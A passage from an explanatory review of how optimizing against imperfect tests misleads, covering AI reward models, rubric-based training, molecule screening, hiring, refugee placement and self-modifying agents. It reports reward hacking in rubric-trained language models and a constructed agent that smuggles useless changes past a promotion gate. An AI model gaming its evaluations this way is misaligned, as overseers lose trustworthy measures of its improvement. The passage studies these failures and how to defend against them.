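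Other recent work suggests that a more accurate screen is not always a better target for optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, with AI judges choosing the better of two stories at each step. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others answered directly. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size tested. Yet the direct judges trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, as measured by the gold judge. Likewise, a version of one judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

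The gold judge was a language model that answered directly, which may have favoured writers trained by judges of the same type. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the writer trained by a direct judge in only 42, close to a tie. The evidence that a judge's accuracy on old candidates can mislead is therefore stronger than the evidence that either type of judge is better. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Unlike in the 2022 experiments, writer size affected when quality began to decline. Under a reasoning judge, the quality of an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 130, compared with step 320 for a writer half that size. High ratings could also hide a loss of variety. In one run, the best-rated version of the writer began 94%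 of its stories with the same line.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a reason overall accuracy predicts so little. In its theory, results depend on how well the score works among the highest-value answers, which an average over all answers can hide.

Developers have also begun to replace a single learned score with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained this way on medical questions. Frontier AI judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric left out things that mattered, so even judges that applied it correctly rewarded worse answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports another medical run in which the score on a separate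 test peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score on the rubric in use climbed to 72%.

Theory now explains why adding candidates can make best-of-n perform worse, and some methods limit the damage. Huang (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proves that best-of-n selects for errors in the reward model when n is large, and proposes a selection rule that accounts for uncertainty in the scores and does not get worse as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which further optimization must eventually reduce true value, and gives a procedure for choosing how hard to optimize. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving under a rule that penalizes unfamiliar answers. The decline therefore depends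 on both the score and the selection rule, and a more careful rule can postpone or avoid it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the limit of very strong optimization, where an agent that knows its environment well chooses whatever outcome scores highest on a fixed, imperfect objective. The paper assumes that the range of possible outcomes is vast, that most of them are nearly worthless, and that the objective contains too little information about what people want. Under these conditions, the agent does worse than one acting at random, because random action rarely produces an extreme outcome of any kind. An agent with suitably limited abilities still produces valuable outcomes. The conditions fit an agent acting freely in the world better than a laboratory picking from a list of molecules.

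### Molecules designed to score well

Drug researchers face a version of the rare-flaw problem when they screen molecules with docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. Suppose such a program greatly overrated one molecule in a million. A library of 2 million molecules would include about two of these mistakes, while the 29 billion molecules in Enamine's catalogue would include about 29,000, more than enough to fill a list of the top thousand.

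A generator can both find a predictor's existing errors and design molecules that exploit them. Measuring a molecule's properties is expensive, so researchers often train a predictor on the molecules they have measured, use it to train a generator, and then use the same predictor to judge the generator's output. Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023) show in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies* that the resulting estimate of quality is biased in two ways.

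One bias comes from using the same limited data to guide the generator and to evaluate its molecules. The predictor picks up chance errors from those data, the generator finds molecules that score well partly because of them, and the evaluation repeats the errors. If the predictor is right on average and the generator maximizes its predictions, this bias makes the molecules look too good. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of measured molecules. The other bias arises when the predictor is too simple to capture the true property, so it would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. It tends to grow as the generator moves towards molecules unlike the measured ones.

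Kajino and colleagues reduced the bias from reusing data by resampling the data many times to estimate that bias, then subtracting it. This worked better than splitting the data to train one predictor for the generator and another for the evaluation. They argue that splitting works less well here than in ordinary machine learning because half the data must train a new predictor, which has its own errors. They could reduce the other bias by keeping generated molecules close to the measured ones, but the molecules then improved less, so a laboratory that wants unusual molecules has to accept less reliable predictions.

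Library size can also distort comparisons between generators even when no one is exploiting a predictor. Özçelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How evaluation choices distort the outcome of generative drug discovery*, analysed about a billion designs and found that the number of molecules sampled from a generator strongly affects measures of how diverse they are and how closely they resemble known molecules. Researchers can therefore rank generators wrongly if they sample too few designs. A larger library makes these measures more dependable and can improve an estimate of what a generator usually produces, but it can also make the generator's single highest-scoring molecule less trustworthy.

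### When candidates differ in their ability to manipulate the screen

If every candidate gets the same bonus, their ranking doesn't change. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, build a general model of what happens when the bonuses differ. An employer wants to fill a fixed number of jobs. The employer can see each applicant's *observable quality*, such as qualifications and work history, but not their *latent quality*, L, which covers everything else that matters for the job. Applicants submit a report about L, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. They can exaggerate, and how hard this is depends on their *manipulation ability*, θ, such as their skill at using AI to polish an application. Qian and Yu assume that θ is independent of L among applicants with the same observable quality.

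Suppose a job is worth 1 to an applicant of true quality L, and exaggerating by e costs the applicant (e/θ)². Exaggerating by more than θ would cost more than the job is worth, so the applicant can meet a required report r only if L + θ is at least r. If θ rises by 10 for everyone, the employer can raise r by 10 and hire the same people. When θ varies more between applicants, however, passing depends less on their quality. Suppose L runs from 0 to 1 and θ is spread evenly, independently of L, over a range of width s. For a requirement in the middle of the range, the best applicants' chance of passing is higher than the worst applicants' by 1/s, which is 50 percentage points at s = 2 and one point at s = 100.

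Qian and Yu prove that, as differences in θ grow without limit, the gain from using reports goes to zero under every hiring rule, including rules that admit people by lottery. The best rule then approaches hiring on observable quality alone. They call this *strategic feature collapse*.

For any finite s, reports keep some value if the employer sets the requirement extremely high. In the example, suppose the requirement equals the largest θ in the group plus a. An applicant with L below a cannot pass, however skilled at exaggeration, and an applicant with L above a passes with probability (L − a)/s. The test rejects almost everyone, but it passes no one with low latent quality. If a good applicant is one with L above a, the true positive rate in the odds rule is tiny and the false positive rate is zero.

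Qian and Yu propose a remedy, *dual-track screening*, that uses this fact. The employer hires applicants above a cutoff in observable quality without asking for a report. Some applicants below the cutoff may try to meet a very high reporting requirement, set separately for each level of observable quality. To keep the number of hires the same, the employer raises the cutoff slightly. Under further assumptions about costs and the distribution of θ, this scheme captures nearly all of the gain that any rule could get from reports when s is large. That gain is proportional to 1/s.

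In one worked case, the employer hires half the applicants. Hiring on observable quality alone yields a total value of 1.375 per applicant in the pool, and dual-track screening adds about 0.01/s after subtracting the applicants' costs. Below the cutoff, an applicant at the 40th percentile of observable quality needs an L above 0.55 to have a chance, and one at the 10th percentile needs an L above 0.70.

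The scheme requires the employer to know the upper limit of manipulation ability in each group. If there is no limit, the gain of order 1/s disappears. The scheme also assumes that θ is independent of L. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI assistance helps weaker writers and lower-quality applicants most, which would violate this assumption. They also warn that an employer that ignores applicants' costs may demand reports that no longer affect whom it hires. In an extreme case, applicants spend almost the full value of the job on meeting the requirement, and the employer hires the same people it would have chosen from their work histories.

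The model suggests where a screen is most vulnerable, although molecules and research ideas do not decide how much to exaggerate. If one generator inflates all its candidates' scores about equally, the scores can still rank them. A pool that mixes heavily optimized candidates with ordinary ones is harder to rank, because differences in optimization can affect scores more than differences in value do. Evidence that the generator cannot easily influence would correspond to observable quality in the model, and a laboratory should give it more weight as differences in optimization grow.

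## Why later tests tell survivors apart less well

So far, the later test in the running example has passed 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, both among the screen's survivors and among ordinary candidates. Real later tests usually do worse on survivors. Survivors resemble one another more than ordinary candidates do, so the later test has less difference to detect. Many also passed because the screen overrated them, and the later test may overrate them too.

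### Range restriction

University admissions show how selection makes a test less predictive. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose entrance test scores correlated at 0.57 with their later success as students. The simulated university admitted the 20% with the highest sum of test score and school grades. Among those admitted, the correlation was only 0.37. This effect, called *range restriction*, arose because admission had removed the weak applicants, whose low scores and poor results had produced much of the correlation.

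A real university would see only the 0.37, because it never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Someone who judged the test by that figure would underrate its value for choosing among applicants. Zimmermann and colleagues quote Cyril Burt, who called this a "time-honoured fallacy". A laboratory can make the opposite mistake by evaluating a later test on ordinary candidates and assuming it will work equally well on survivors.

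*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, where selection uses the test under study, from indirect restriction, where it uses some other variable. A later test, Y, is subject to indirect restriction because the laboratory has already selected on X, an earlier screen.

The size of the effect follows from the normal model. Suppose that X, Y and V are jointly normal, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the laboratory keeps candidates with X of at least t. Let i be the survivors' average score, and let

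k = i × (i − t).

The variance of X among survivors is 1 − k, so k is the share of the variance that selection removes. For the top 1%, t is 2.33, i is 2.67 and k is about 0.90.

Y and V can each be split into a part that follows X and a remainder unrelated to X:

Y = r_XY × X + remainder, and V = r_XV × X + remainder.

Selecting on X shrinks only the parts that follow X. The variance of Y falls from 1 to 1 − k × r_XY², the variance of V falls from 1 to 1 − k × r_XV², and their covariance falls from r_YV to r_YV − k × r_XY × r_XV. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the later test's predictive validity among survivors:

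(r_YV − k × r_XY × r_XV) / √[(1 − k × r_XY²) × (1 − k × r_XV²)].

Suppose the screen has a validity of 0.5 and the later test 0.6. If their errors are independent, the two tests correlate only because both track V, so r_XY is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If they share errors, r_XY is higher, for example 0.7.

| Candidates kept | Later test's validity, independent errors (r_XY = 0.3) | Later test's validity, shared errors (r_XY = 0.7) |
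|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top half | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Top 1% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.55 | 0.42 |

If the later test's errors are independent of the screen's, even a very strict screen makes the test only slightly worse at telling survivors apart. The loss is much larger when the two share errors, and over half of it occurs when the laboratory discards just the lower-scoring half of the pool. The screen's own scores lose the most accuracy, with their correlation with true value falling from 0.50 in the whole pool to 0.18 in the top 1%, so a laboratory learns little by ranking its finalists on those scores.

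A later test with a fixed pass mark can perform worse than these correlations suggest. Suppose 1% of candidates are good and the later test passes 5% of all bad candidates. Among bad candidates in the screen's top 1%, roughly 15% pass if the errors are independent and roughly 60% pass if r_XY is 0.7. The increase to 15% occurs because bad candidates that survive the screen are usually better than other bad candidates. The base case left this out because it divided candidates only into good and bad. The further increase to 60% comes from shared errors. A higher pass mark would reject more bad survivors, but also some good ones.

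### Why agreement between tests is weak evidence

People often trust a cheap test because its results agree with those of a better one. In the normal model, agreement has two sources:

r_XY = r_XV × r_YV + c × √[(1 − r_XV²) × (1 − r_YV²)],

where c is the correlation between the two tests' errors. Two tests that correlate at 0.7 might both be excellent, with validities of 0.84 and independent errors. They might also both be worthless, with validities of zero and errors that correlate at 0.7. Their agreement is the same in both cases.

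Strong agreement between the screen and the later test can be a bad sign. If other evidence puts their validities at 0.5 and 0.6, independent errors would produce a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. A correlation of 0.7 then means the errors correlate at about 0.58, and a candidate that the screen overrated will probably score too high on the later test too.

AI judges can agree because they respond to the same surface features. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three frontier models grade the work of 32 language models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. Sharing only a rubric's structure restored 62% of their total agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores largely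 on shared surface features.

Human graders may respond to such features too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only the surface form of answers to correctly predict 55% to 67% of the verdicts in five public collections, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. The voters may still have considered substance, because better answers may also look different. But an AI judge could match many of their votes without assessing substance, so a check against human votes may not reveal the problem.

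Errors do less harm when they affect all candidates equally. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works this out for a comparison of two versions of an AI system. If a judge has the same true and false positive rates on both versions, then

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

A judge that passes 90% of every version's good answers and 5% of its bad ones shrinks the differences between versions by 15% but keeps their order. Suppose the old version gives good answers 70% of the time and the new one 60%. The judge passes 64.5% of the old version's answers and 56% of the new one's, so it correctly ranks the old version higher. Now suppose developers have tuned the new version against a similar judge, and 40% of its bad answers pass. Its pass rate rises to 70%, so the judge ranks it above the old version even though it gives fewer good answers.

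Averaging over many answers partly cancels random errors, but not errors in the same direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which an AI judge gave a piece of work 4 out of 5 and a human gave it 2. It classes such leniency as a consistent bias, which an optimizer can exploit. If two judges are lenient about the same faults, a system tuned to score well with one will tend to score well with the other.

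### The running example with shared errors

Once the generator had learned what the screen rewards, 80 good candidates and 4,950 bad ones passed it, and about 20% of the final group was good. Suppose the two tests also share errors, so that the later test passes 40% of the bad survivors instead of 5%. It then passes 64 good candidates and 1,980 bad ones, so only about 3% of the final group is good. Under the odds rule, the later test multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 2 instead of 16.

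The later test can have a false positive rate of 40% without repeating every mistake the screen made. About 495 of the 4,950 bad survivors would have passed the screen anyway, and the other 4,455 passed because of what the generator had learned. If the later test still passes 5% of the 495, it needs to pass only about 44% of the 4,455 to reach 40% overall. Shared errors can also help good candidates that both tests overrate. But even if all 80 good survivors passed the later test, the share of good candidates among those that passed would rise only to about 4%.

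The table gives the final share of good candidates with each problem alone and with both together.

| | Later test passes 5% of bad survivors | Later test passes 40% of bad survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Screen passes 5% of bad candidates | 72% | 24% |
| Screen passes 50% of bad candidates | 20% | 3% |

With either problem alone, at least one in five of the remaining candidates is good, but with both, only about one in 32 is, even though all of them have passed two tests. The two problems are likely to occur together because a generator that optimizes against the screen produces many candidates with the particular flaws the screen misses.

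### Several imperfect tests in a row

Scannell and Bosley extended their model of drug discovery to several tests in a row to examine whether adding more tests helps. The best tenth of candidates count as good, and each test's pass mark is set so that a tenth of the original pool would pass. Every test has the same correlation with true value and with every other test.

| Tests | Each test's correlation with true value | Candidates screened per good one found |
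|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 14 |
| Two | 0.7 | 33 |
| Three | 0.6 | 70 |

Since one candidate in ten is good, the single test finds about 71% of the good candidates, the pair about 30% and the trio about 14%. The single test also has the highest positive predictive value, so adding tests misses more good candidates without making those that pass more likely to be good. Each further test adds less than the one before, especially when the tests are strongly correlated.

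These tests share errors by construction. They correlate at 0.7, whereas two tests with validities of 0.7 and independent errors would correlate at 0.49. The effect is clearest if a laboratory averages the scores instead of setting a pass mark for each test. If the tests all correlate at 0.6 with true value and with one another, the validity of the average cannot exceed about 0.77, however many tests are included, because averaging removes the errors specific to each test but not the errors they share. With independent errors, eight tests of the same quality would reach 0.9.

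Scannell and Bosley found that an additional test can even make the final group worse when it correlates strongly with the screen but only weakly with true value. This follows from the formula for range restriction, under which the later test's validity among survivors is positive only if r_YV is greater than k × r_XY × r_XV. Suppose a screen with a validity of 0.5 keeps the top 10%, and a later test correlates at 0.7 with the screen. The later test must then have a validity above 0.29 in the whole pool to be of any use on the survivors.

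If the later test's validity is only 0.2, its correlation with true value among survivors is about −0.13. A high Y is a mildly good sign in an ordinary candidate, but in a survivor it mostly suggests that the candidate passed the screen because of something that raises scores on both tests but isn't part of true value. Candidates that pass the screen average 0.88 standard deviations above the pool in true value, while those that also reach the top 10% on the later test average only 0.78, so the second test leaves the laboratory with a worse group.

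A set of tests has a higher positive predictive value when the tests correlate less with each other. Scannell and Bosley say this is why counter-screens work, and why measures of toxicity, absorption and efficacy are much more informative together. But few candidates do well on several unrelated measures, so the laboratory must screen more candidates for each good one it finds. Scannell and Bosley advise adding tests that plausibly relate to the outcome in patients but correlate little with the existing tests. A company that judges new tests by how well they match its old ones will tend to choose highly correlated tests instead.

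### Models that grade what similar models optimized

Errors are especially likely to overlap when the later test is a predictive model similar to the one that chose the candidates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, February 2026) simulates such a case, based on the placement of refugees in US cities. Researchers had proposed training a model on past placements to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, and choosing the placements with the highest predicted employment. They had also used predictive models to estimate how much the new placements would help.

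The simulation copied the main features of the real data, with 43 locations, 33,000 refugees for training and 1,000 for each evaluation. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Some people did better everywhere and some locations were better for everyone, but no one was especially suited to a particular location. With every location filled to capacity, reassigning people could not raise expected employment. The predictive models still estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published work on real refugees.

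The size of the false gain depended on the type of model. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave the largest false gain in the main simulation, but two alternatives gave larger ones under other settings. Grading the placements with models trained on resampled data removed most of the bias for one type of model, reduced it for another and left it unchanged for the third.

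Bastani and colleagues prove that the bias can persist even when the model used to grade the placements is trained on entirely separate data. In their example, nearly all past refugees went to city B and almost none to city A. A personal trait x, which averages zero, raises the outcome by b × x in both cities. The data show that x matters in B but include too few cases from A to show whether it matters equally there. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, therefore splits the effect into a general half and a half specific to B. The model then predicts that people with a negative x will do better in A, because it applies only half of their disadvantage there. The predicted average gain from sending them to A is about 0.2 × b, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on a fresh sample will split the effect in the same way and appear to confirm the gain.

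The two models share errors even though they share no data, because the errors come from the method. Fresh data therefore does not expose the mistake as it would in the usual winner's curse, where the errors in fresh data are independent. Both models also predict past outcomes accurately, because past data contain few of the unusual placements that the optimizer tends to select. The problem may be widespread. Bastani and colleagues identified 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the researchers estimated the gains with a model, and in 35 of those they used the same model that had made the decisions.

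The simulation shows that this kind of grading can report a large gain where none exists. Bastani and colleagues point out that it does not show that the real refugee policies fail. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). One of their methods uses no predictive model. It includes only refugees whose actual city happened to match the proposed one, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. Two others start from a model's predictions and correct them with actual outcomes.

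In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the predictive model estimated that the policies would raise this by 13.2 percentage points. The three other methods estimated gains of 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original result, possibly because their models made cautious predictions. But two of the three confidence intervals include zero, including the one for the largest estimate, which runs from about −0.4 to 28.8 points. In newer data, the predictive model estimated a gain of 8.4 points, while the method without a model estimated 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. The policies probably help, but the evidence for this comes from actual outcomes and is much less precise than the models' own estimates appear.

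AI developers and laboratories face the same problem with *surrogates*, cheap models that predict the results of expensive experiments. A surrogate that only suggests what to test is a screen, but it also becomes the later test if people report its predictions as results. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied both uses on three design problems, such as choosing the settings for a machine-learning program. They had the true results for all 17,353 options, so they could check every choice.

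In one experiment, Ma and Zhao trained a surrogate only on the worse half of the options and let it choose the best option without any check. It predicted a score of 0.43 for its choice, but the true score was 0.34. The difference was 22% of the range of scores, and the best available option beat the chosen one by 38% of the range. Ma and Zhao also prove that a search can fail completely if it treats predictions as measurements. In their construction, the search certifies the wrong one of two options every time without running any experiments, because all its confidence comes from the surrogate's predictions agreeing with one another.

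A surrogate's average accuracy is a poor predictor of this problem. Suppose half of 10,000 options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a surrogate predicts all of them perfectly except for one worthless option, which it scores at 1.1. The surrogate accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in value, but the option it ranks highest is worthless. In the experiments, two surrogates built in the same way each overrated about a quarter of the options by more than an allowed margin. When each was used to choose among 1,000 options, one never picked an option overrated by more than that margin and the other always did.

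Ma and Zhao could distinguish such cases by testing the options the surrogate chose. They repeatedly drew a pool, let the surrogate choose from it, and checked whether a new option drawn at random was clearly better than the choice. Across 432 surrogates, the result had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with how much value the surrogate's choices lost, or 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 rounds of checking. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of variation explained, had a rank correlation with that loss as low as 0.33 on one problem.

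### When the later test keeps its power

The same mathematics supports staged testing when errors are independent. Among the screen's top 1%, range restriction alone lowers a later test's validity only from 0.60 to 0.55. The survivors' true values also vary almost as much as those of the whole pool.

The survivors are also a better group to choose from. If 1% of the original pool is good, about 13% of the top 1% by screen score are good. Consider a laboratory that can run only 100 later tests. If it tests 100 random candidates and picks the highest scorer, that candidate's expected true value is about 1.5 standard deviations above the pool's average. If it first screens 10,000 candidates and tests the top 100, the expected value rises to about 2.5 standard deviations when the screen and the later test have independent errors, and to about 2.3 when they share errors (r_XY = 0.7). Picking the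 top scorer on the screen without any later tests would give an average of 1.9.

So in a fixed pool, even a later test that shares many of the screen's errors can improve the choice of candidate. The collapse to 3% in the running example happened only because the generator filled the pool with candidates the screen overrates, without making more good ones.

Ma and Zhao show how many evaluations a screen can save when the later test is sound. In one search, a good surrogate suggested options, and the researchers chose among them using only true evaluations. They reached their target after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 when they picked options at random. A surrogate trained on the worse half of the options made poor suggestions and wasted evaluations, but it did not make the final recommendation less trustworthy. On another problem, finding a design in the top 1% took one twenty-fifth as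 many evaluations when the researchers tested only a surrogate's top pick from every 100 designs. Counting the evaluations used to train and check the surrogate, a search that produced 100 such designs still took one-fourteenth as many.

Ma and Zhao prove that errors in the surrogate cannot make this kind of search more likely to certify a wrong result, even if someone designs the surrogate to mislead. The proof assumes that a true evaluation measures exactly what matters, apart from random noise that averages out with repetition. An animal study that overrates the same molecules as the laboratory assay violates this assumption, and repeating the study would reduce the noise but not the bias.

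## What volume and reuse do to later tests

A later test can pass bad candidates by chance even if it measures the right thing and shares no errors with the screen. This happens more often as the number of candidates grows, and even more often if the test's results guide the design of new candidates. When testing capacity is limited, each candidate may also be tested less thoroughly.

### More candidates, more false passes

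Suppose a later test has a false positive rate of 5% and a laboratory uses it on 20 worthless candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one false pass. Among 200 worthless candidates, about ten will pass.

The laboratory can limit the chance of any false pass to 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the candidates, a method called the *Bonferroni correction*. With 20 candidates, each must pass a test that a worthless one passes 0.25% of the time. The stricter standard also rejects more real improvements, unless the laboratory collects more data on each candidate. The last column of the table shows how much more data it needs to keep an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a given size, assuming normal errors.

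| Worthless candidates | Expected false passes at 5% | Corrected false positive rate | Data needed per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.25% | 2.2 times as much |
| 200 | 10 | 0.025% | 3.0 times as much |
| 1,600 | 80 | 0.003% | 3.8 times as much |

How much stricter the later test must be depends on the quality of the extra candidates. In the base case, 100 of 10,000 candidates were good, and 72% of those that passed both tests were good. With ten times as many candidates of the same quality, about 640 good ones and 250 bad ones pass, so the share is still 72%. But if the extra 90,000 candidates are all worthless, as when a generator is running out of good candidates, 64 good ones and 250 bad ones pass, and the share falls to 20%. To restore it, the later test's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5% without rejecting more good candidates.

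The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for a laboratory that can tolerate a few false passes among many real ones. It makes more sense when a single false pass would do serious damage, for example because all later work will build on it.

### When test results guide the next candidates

The Bonferroni correction assumes that nobody used the test's earlier results to design the candidates. Suppose an agent makes 100 small changes to a program, none of which has any real effect, and learns only whether each one raised or lowered the program's score on a fixed set of questions. About 50 raise it by chance, by 0.8 standard errors on average. If these score changes add up, combining the 50 raises the score by about 40 times the standard error of a single change. The combination's standard error is only √50, or about 7, times as large, so the new program appears better by 5.6 standard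 errors. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests requires only 3.3, so the new program passes even though it is no better than the original.

The agent gradually learned about the questions from the results, without ever seeing them, and built a program that suited those particular questions. This made the later test another screen for it to optimize against.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied this problem in AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, an agent proposes K new versions, and a gate compares them with the current version on the same set of test tasks. The gate can promote one of them to replace the current version. A promotion is false if the new version is no better on average across the whole population of tasks that the test set came from.

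Their main negative result concerns gates that promote the best candidate if its measured advantage exceeds √(2λ) standard errors, where λ can vary with the round and the number of earlier promotions. Before the first promotion, λ must grow about as fast as the logarithm of the number of candidates tried. If it stays below that logarithm by a fixed factor, the probability of a false promotion tends to one as candidates accumulate, provided the test set is large enough for the result to hold. This happens because the luckiest of N worthless candidates appears better by roughly √(2 log N) standard errors. For 1,600 candidates, setting λ to half the logarithm gives a threshold of 2.7 standard errors. If the candidates are all worthless and independent, at least one will exceed that threshold with 99.5% probability.

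That part of the result holds even if the agent ignores all feedback. An agent that uses feedback can do more damage, so after P promotions in t rounds, λ must be about P × log(Kt/P). To prove this, Sun and colleagues built an agent that attaches a useless quirk to each small but real improvement. It remembers which quirks came with a promotion, then submits a candidate that adds all those quirks again but no real improvement. If each of P quirks appears to help by *a* standard errors, together they appear to help by *a*√P. A threshold that doesn't depend on the number of past promotions will therefore eventually let such a candidate through.

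The proof covers a worst case, with an agent built to defeat the gate and graded scores instead of pass/fail results. Sun and colleagues note that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

### A gate designed for reuse

Sun and colleagues propose a gate called REUSE, which tells the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any, and never reveals scores. The agent can then learn about the test tasks only from the sequence of past decisions. If there were p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds, the number of possible sequences is C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds with promotions. For any one sequence, the next candidates would be the same whatever the test tasks were, so an ordinary statistical test of them is valid. REUSE corrects for every candidate in every sequence that could have occurred, by giving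 each comparison an error allowance of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

Here α is the accepted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, such as 5%. The terms t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) divide α over any number of rounds and promotions. In the experiments, half of each share went to the promotion test and half to a lower bound on the improvement achieved.

With eight candidates per round, the allowance falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to two in a billion in round ten after two promotions. If the test set has 2,000 tasks and the old and new versions get different results on a tenth of them, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points to 4.5. An agent can avoid much of this increase by choosing one candidate with its own development data and using the test set rarely. For the fourth test after three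 promotions, the allowance is then 0.000125, and the smallest detectable improvement is about 3.1 points.

In the experiments, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that predicts forest type from terrain data. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 separate examples to determine which promotions were false. The table gives results over 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples.

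| Promotion rule | False promotions | Final improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer, if it beats the current version | 75 of 390 | 7.04 |
| Each candidate tested at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 candidates | 0 of 38 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 |

The false promotions did little harm here, since the simplest rule ended with as much real improvement as REUSE. Its score on the reused test set overstated its final improvement by only 0.43 points. If every candidate were worthless, the 5% test would be expected to make about 80 false passes per run. It made only four in 30 runs, probably because most proposals made the program worse or repeated earlier ones. A larger test set most helped the strictest rule, Bonferroni, whose final improvement rose to 6.90 points with 10,000 examples. The highest-scorer rule still made 71 false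 promotions with that larger set.

REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni rule probably owes a lot to how rarely it used the test set. Its agent first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when the draft looked clearly better there. In ten further runs, REUSE used the test set about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues made it test a candidate every round, it still made no false promotions, but its promotions fell from three per run to about one.

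The guarantee requires the test examples to be independent of everything the agent starts with, so it fails if the language model saw them in training. It also covers only improvement on the kind of task in the test set. If those tasks reward something other than true value, REUSE can promote a long series of real improvements in that instead.

### Using the held-out test less often

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes another loop that limits access to its test. The loop repairs an AI agent that answers questions about long chat histories. It tries a repair on 100 held-out questions only if the repair passes automatic checks and improves results on the 50 questions that the loop uses to diagnose failures. A language model wrote 44 repairs over five runs. Of these, 28 failed the earlier checks, and 14 of the remaining 16 passed the held-out test.

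A held-out test stays useful longer if the loop uses it less, because each use reveals something about its questions. If the agent learns only whether each repair passed, there are at most 2^(k−1) possible sequences of results before the kth decision. In the busiest run, seven repairs reached the held-out questions, so there were at most 64 possible sequences before the last decision. If all 14 repairs had reached them, there could have been 8,192. With fewer possible sequences, the agent has fewer ways to fit its repairs to the questions. Revealing exact scores would allow many more sequences.

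Limiting access does not help much if the gate is too lenient. This gate promoted any repair that did not lower accuracy on the 100 questions, so a worthless repair had at least an even chance of passing. In the busiest run, the loop promoted six repairs, but the final agent corrected seven of the original agent's wrong answers and missed six questions the original had answered correctly, a net gain of only one. Nakajima concludes that the loop kept promoting repairs after they had stopped producing real gains, and proposes a higher pass mark and a stopping rule.

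The other four runs gained 5 to 10 percentage points on the held-out questions. If a repair changes whether 12 of 100 answers are right, the standard error of the net gain is about 3.5 points, so a gain below about 7 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The results of two of the five runs were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The runs drew their questions from the same pool of 500, so their held-out sets overlapped.

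These results suggest that the loop usually helps, but the sample is too small to show how quickly repeated use weakens the test. Measuring that would require a third set of questions not used in any decision, which Nakajima proposes for future work. The evidence that the held-out questions were needed is stronger. In an earlier run, an 18-point gain on the diagnosis questions shrank to 4 points on held-out ones.

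### Estimating the winner's performance after a search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for developers who have finished searching and just want to know how well the result will perform. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and collects questions that the search did not use. SIREN randomly splits these questions in half, uses one half to give each candidate a weight, and averages the candidates' scores on the other half with those weights. It then averages the results of ten such splits. A candidate that was lucky on the first half gets more weight, but that luck does not raise its score on the second half.

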